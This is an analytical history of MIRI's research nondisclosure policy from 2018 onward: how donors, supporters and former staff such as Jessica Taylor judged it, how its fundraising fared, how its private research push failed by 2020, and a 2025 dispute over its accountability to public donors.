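The closest thing to a stated reason for releasing "Embedded Agency" came a year later, when MIRI reported that Garrabrant considered "Risks from Learned Optimization" about as important as "Embedded Agency" for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. MIRI was "extremely happy" with the discussion and research that "Risks from Learned Optimization" had prompted elsewhere, and said that writing it had clarified MIRI's own thinking. These comments show what MIRI valued in such work after releasing it, but they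 don't establish why it released "Embedded Agency."

Much of what else MIRI published in 2019 also either asked outsiders to help with a problem or had been public for some time. In "Thoughts on Human Models", Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher, urged others to prioritize alignment approaches that work well without the AI modeling humans. MIRI said it wanted to see what other groups would come up with. It also published a guide for people starting alignment research groups. That year, a leading philosophy journal accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein had presented at a workshop in 2017. The most plausible inference is that MIRI released "Embedded Agency" because it too explained known problems that others could work on, and because Demski and Garrabrant wanted to write about them publicly.

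Recruitment may also have influenced these decisions. Agent foundations needed mathematicians who shared MIRI's taste in problems, and public writing helped them find MIRI and show what they could do. Soares had come to MIRI that way himself. *Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019 compared to in 2013?*, a reader's 2019 question on LessWrong, describes his path. He discovered the forum in 2013 while working as an engineer at Google, spent five months studying mathematical logic and related subjects, attended a MIRI workshop, and became a research fellow in April 2014. In the 2018 announcement, he recommended "Embedded Agency" to people who wanted to learn more about the field.

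But recruitment is unlikely to be the main explanation. The same reader, who counted anyone who had published on agent foundations as a mathematician, found no new mathematicians among the hires MIRI had announced since mid-2017. A MIRI researcher guessed that it had become somewhat harder for mathematicians to join because MIRI had moved some of its management capacity to the new directions. MIRI also didn't usually find staff through public forums by then. In December 2019, it said that its hires typically came from its workshops for computer scientists, and it planned to run ten the following year.

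## How did critics and supporters read the contrast, and what happened next?

The nondisclosure policy caused particular trouble for donors who chose between AI safety groups based on their published research. One such donor reviewed the field every year, comparing each group's research with its budget to help others decide where to give. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there, and had donated to it for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. He stopped donating to MIRI in December 2018, a month after it announced the policy.

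He found "Embedded Agency" a very intuitive explanation of many of the problems MIRI worked on, but thought little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible papers. He wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. These included Demski's illustrated guide to some logical induction results, Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's amplification proposal, and a paper by Garrabrant and David Manheim on the forms of Goodhart's law. Most of these explained or criticized existing ideas, so a donor had few new results to judge.

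A year earlier, the reviewer had understood that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programs. He now thought all of its programs were essentially secret. That was an exaggeration, because MIRI kept releasing agent foundations work, but the policy's wording gave him good reason to think so.

### Paying for research that donors can't read

The reviewer accepted that MIRI might be right to keep secrets. If donors refuse to fund research they can't read, they tempt researchers to publish dangerous findings for money, but if they fund anyone who says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", they invite abuse. MIRI might also have been silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and didn't want to get caught. In 2019 he added that MIRI's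 researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless projects.

He considered whether donors could rely on the researchers' character, but this would work only if the researchers were impeccably moral people whose moral code the donors understood, and he didn't think that was true of MIRI or of many other organizations. A more practical option was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it to small donors. He wrote that if MIRI was doing this, it was keeping it secret from him.

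He wrote his donation decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own first. In 2018 he chose the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2019 he planned to support both again, along with the research group Ought and a fund that makes small grants. In both years he said he could not "in good faith" give to MIRI because it disclosed so little. He also noted that MIRI already had a large budget.

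One MIRI supporter replied at length to the 2019 review. The supporter had never relied on other experts to check MIRI's work and had found most of its papers confusing, but trusted its leaders because they had recognized early that AI could be catastrophic and because their broader reasoning made sense. "Embedded Agency" was the first thing that made the purpose of the technical research clear to the supporter. The supporter estimated that MIRI's researchers had by then spent something like four years on ideas the supporter couldn't follow, so another three or four years without much explanation seemed acceptable, as long as a good explanation came at the end.

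This is a reasonable argument for patience, but MIRI was publishing papers throughout the earlier period, so specialists could read the work even if this supporter couldn't. The supporter also counted Soares's private solution to the tiling problem as a sign of progress, trusted his account of it, and hoped that MIRI would write it up, which it apparently never did.

Another commenter gave an example that favors the reviewer. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had asked people to evaluate MIRI's work and, as the commenter remembered it, made a substantial donation because they liked the paper on logical induction. The supporter agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had previously thought MIRI's research was "pretty terrible". If both commenters remembered correctly, one published result changed a skeptical funder's mind. A private result could have done that only if MIRI had shown it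 to the funder.

A MIRI-funded researcher, most likely Kosoy, suggested a simpler rule. Donors could fairly judge an alignment organization by its public output alone, but shouldn't rule it out just because it also had private output. The researcher compared private research to management overhead. Donors would prefer all their money to produce visible benefits, but an organization that spends some of it on other things may still be the best choice.

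This rule protects donors from abuse by giving no credit for work they can't see. But it would have been a hard test for MIRI in 2019, when its main focus was private research. "Embedded Agency", "Risks from Learned Optimization" and a few smaller pieces would have had to justify its whole budget.

### The loss of outside criticism

The reviewer also worried that if MIRI hid its best work, the whole field would look unproductive and attract fewer newcomers. The supporter found it funny that the reviewer suspected MIRI of having no good research and also complained that it was hiding its best. But the reviewer could object without knowing which was true, because the field was losing the private work if it was good, and donors were wasting their money if it was bad.

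In 2019 the reviewer added a more specific concern after two academic philosophers criticized functional decision theory, MIRI's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is running. He thought their criticisms were mostly wrong, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were arguing against. He thought secrecy had probably made this isolation from academic work worse.

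MIRI suggested that he mention "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted. The acceptance shows that philosophers were willing to take MIRI's ideas seriously, but not that MIRI had understood theirs. The example is weak evidence against the policy, because MIRI had worked on functional decision theory in public and this had not prevented the misunderstanding.

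The supporter doubted that nondisclosure had deprived MIRI of much criticism, because most of academia and industry had never been interested in its work. A few independent thinkers, including Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it, and the supporter was sad that they couldn't engage with the new research. But both were already saying that they didn't see why MIRI's approach would succeed, and the supporter thought it unlikely that either would have gone on to prove that it would fail.

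Feedback can help without proving that an approach has failed. Demski later came to think that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by removing feedback. He worked at MIRI during these years, so his view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, although nobody knows how quickly the research would have gone in the open. Even the supporter thought secrecy was bad for public discussion, because people working on catastrophic risks were noticing good reasons to keep quiet but weren't planning how the discussion would continue once they went quiet.

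Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. OpenAI had a practical interest in that data, because its charter said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Clark said OpenAI was still in the early stages of working out how to do that. MIRI's experience has been less informative than he might have hoped, because outsiders can see what happened to the organization but can't examine most of what it withheld.

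### Secrecy between colleagues

Some of the criticism came from inside. Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before MIRI announced the nondisclosure policy, so her account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, is evidence about the secrecy that came before it. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops with MIRI.)

Taylor links the secrecy to a change in forecasts around early 2017, when many people in the field, including MIRI's leaders, came to believe that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI then became "very secretive about research", and many of its researchers worked on projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. This agrees with MIRI's own statement that it had been disclosing less since early 2017.

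According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also describes pressure not to discuss AI in public, even in general terms. She says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the subject openly could make such AI arrive sooner.

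If Taylor's account is right, MIRI's early secrecy hindered the free exchange of ideas between colleagues that Soares later hoped the policy would encourage. MIRI may have relaxed the rule by November 2018, or applied it only to some projects.

One commenter, who said that Taylor knew far more about working as a MIRI researcher, had the impression that many researchers preferred this level of secrecy because saying nothing was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. A reply, most likely from Taylor, said that the rule was mandatory. The writer also doubted that an organization that made such poor decisions had a real chance of building safe AI. This doubt about MIRI's competence doesn't depend on having seen the secret research.

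Another commenter thought the policies Taylor described were reasonable. Someone, again probably Taylor, replied that some secrecy between coworkers could make sense, even about which projects existed, but that a ban on asking colleagues about their work hid only who had a secret project. They added that anyone hoping to learn about AI from that information would do better to read more published papers.

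Kosoy had not known about the rule, and it concerned her more than anything else in Taylor's account. As a research associate she received money from MIRI, but she was not an employee and did not know its secrets. She thought that telling only some employees about a project could be justifiable, but that it was "very extreme" to make researchers go through an executive because even the project's existence was too dangerous to mention. She took the rule as a sign that MIRI was overconfident about staying on course without outside critics.

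She thought MIRI might need to protect some ideas about AI, but she saw much less reason to hide its management and high-level plans, and she wanted its supporters to know about rules like this one. She also worried that a scandal at MIRI could damage the whole field, and thought openness would make one less likely. Her criticism is stronger than a general complaint about secrecy because Soares's argument about capabilities spillover doesn't justify hiding management rules.

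### What happened to donations

MIRI's 2018 fundraiser raised $946,981. The next one raised over a third less, bringing in $601,120 from more than 250 donors, including matching funds, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

Both fundraisers took place after the policy was announced, so comparing their totals doesn't show how much MIRI would have raised without it. Fundraisers also supplied only a small part of MIRI's income. The 2018 total was equal to less than a fifth of what donors gave that year, and a few large gifts could easily have outweighed the lost donations. The reviewer's decision shows that MIRI lost at least one regular donor because of the policy, but there is no count of others who left for the same reason.

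MIRI then stopped running public fundraisers for six years. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says MIRI didn't need them because it received generous support in 2020 and 2021. The reviewer had predicted something like this in 2018, when he wrote that an organization with large donors who understood its private work might decide it no longer needed small ones. It is unknown whether MIRI's large donors read any of that work.

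When MIRI returned to public fundraising in 2025, it raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest fundraising result in its history. MIRI was now asking people to support a public campaign, including a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, rather than private research. But far more people were worried about AI by 2025, so the result doesn't show that secrecy had been holding donations back.

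### The end of the research program

In December 2019, MIRI told donors that its research had gone more slowly than it expected. The reviewer gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflected how optimistic an organization was or how eager it was to sell itself. The supporter took it more seriously, because MIRI's yearly reports were among the few ways to tell how its private work was going. Without them, the supporter feared hearing after several years that MIRI had "increasingly realised this research is doomed".

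In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI was looking for other plans, though it continued to support the private research on a smaller scale.

MIRI's admission that the research had failed counts against the reviewer's worst suspicions. An organization that wanted to exploit its donors' trust would have had little reason to admit failure when nobody outside could check. But MIRI withheld the technical details, so other researchers couldn't learn what it had tried and why it didn't work, which could have helped them avoid the same mistakes.

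The supporter had once guessed, in a discussion of CFAR, that a research group could work for about five years before it needed to produce something others could build on. MIRI gave up on its private research push sooner than that, but it never produced the explanation the supporter had been willing to wait for. MIRI's publications list shows no sign that it later released the withheld research.

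MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic about all technical work on alignment. In 2024 they announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. They said that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and they no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time. They had also been surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction after the release of ChatGPT. They didn't cite the nondisclosure policy as a cause of the failure, and their judgment covered both MIRI's public and private research.

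A dissenting note in the announcement argued that MIRI's greatest strength was still research, and that its experience with agent foundations, for example, could help produce theories for regulators to use. In the announcement itself, MIRI said it would continue its alignment programs and expand its research team, partly to communicate its results better. But it closed the agent foundations team later that year, and by the end of 2025 it was supporting only a small amount of technical alignment research. Demski has since looked publicly for collaborators on tiling agents.

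### The argument over MIRI's record in 2025

The old disagreement returned in December 2025, when MIRI asked the public for money again. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the previous several years. The commenter thought secrecy might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The commenter argued that even if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say what kind of projects they were, how many hours it had spent on them, whether they were still running, and what effects they had produced.

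This request was more modest than the reviewer's in 2018. Donors wouldn't have needed to read the research, and people can learn very little about how to build an AI from the number of hours spent on a project.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that people overestimated how much the fear of speeding up AI explained MIRI's reticence. MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default policy because of that fear, but it withheld complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, most of which would probably fail, without justifying each one in detail. Sabien thought donors who wanted to pay for a specific, predictable product should give less to MIRI.

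The commenter wasn't satisfied, and argued that other charities also had varied projects and changed direction, but still had to explain their successes and failures to donors who cared about effectiveness. The commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets.

Speaking personally and not for MIRI, Sabien then said that the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. Sabien said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing, and described it only as an ambitious project in which many people pursued a speculative idea.

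Outsiders can check the first judgment against papers and later research, but they have to take the second largely on trust. Even the dates are unclear, because by December 2020 Soares had already declared the push that began in 2017 a failure, so Sabien may have been describing its final stage or a separate project. Sabien also said that MIRI seemed good at estimating its projects' chances of success, but gave no figures, and added that smaller and clearer projects succeeded more often. When the commenter asked how past projects could help donors judge future ones, Sabien couldn't offer much beyond the success of the book, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before.
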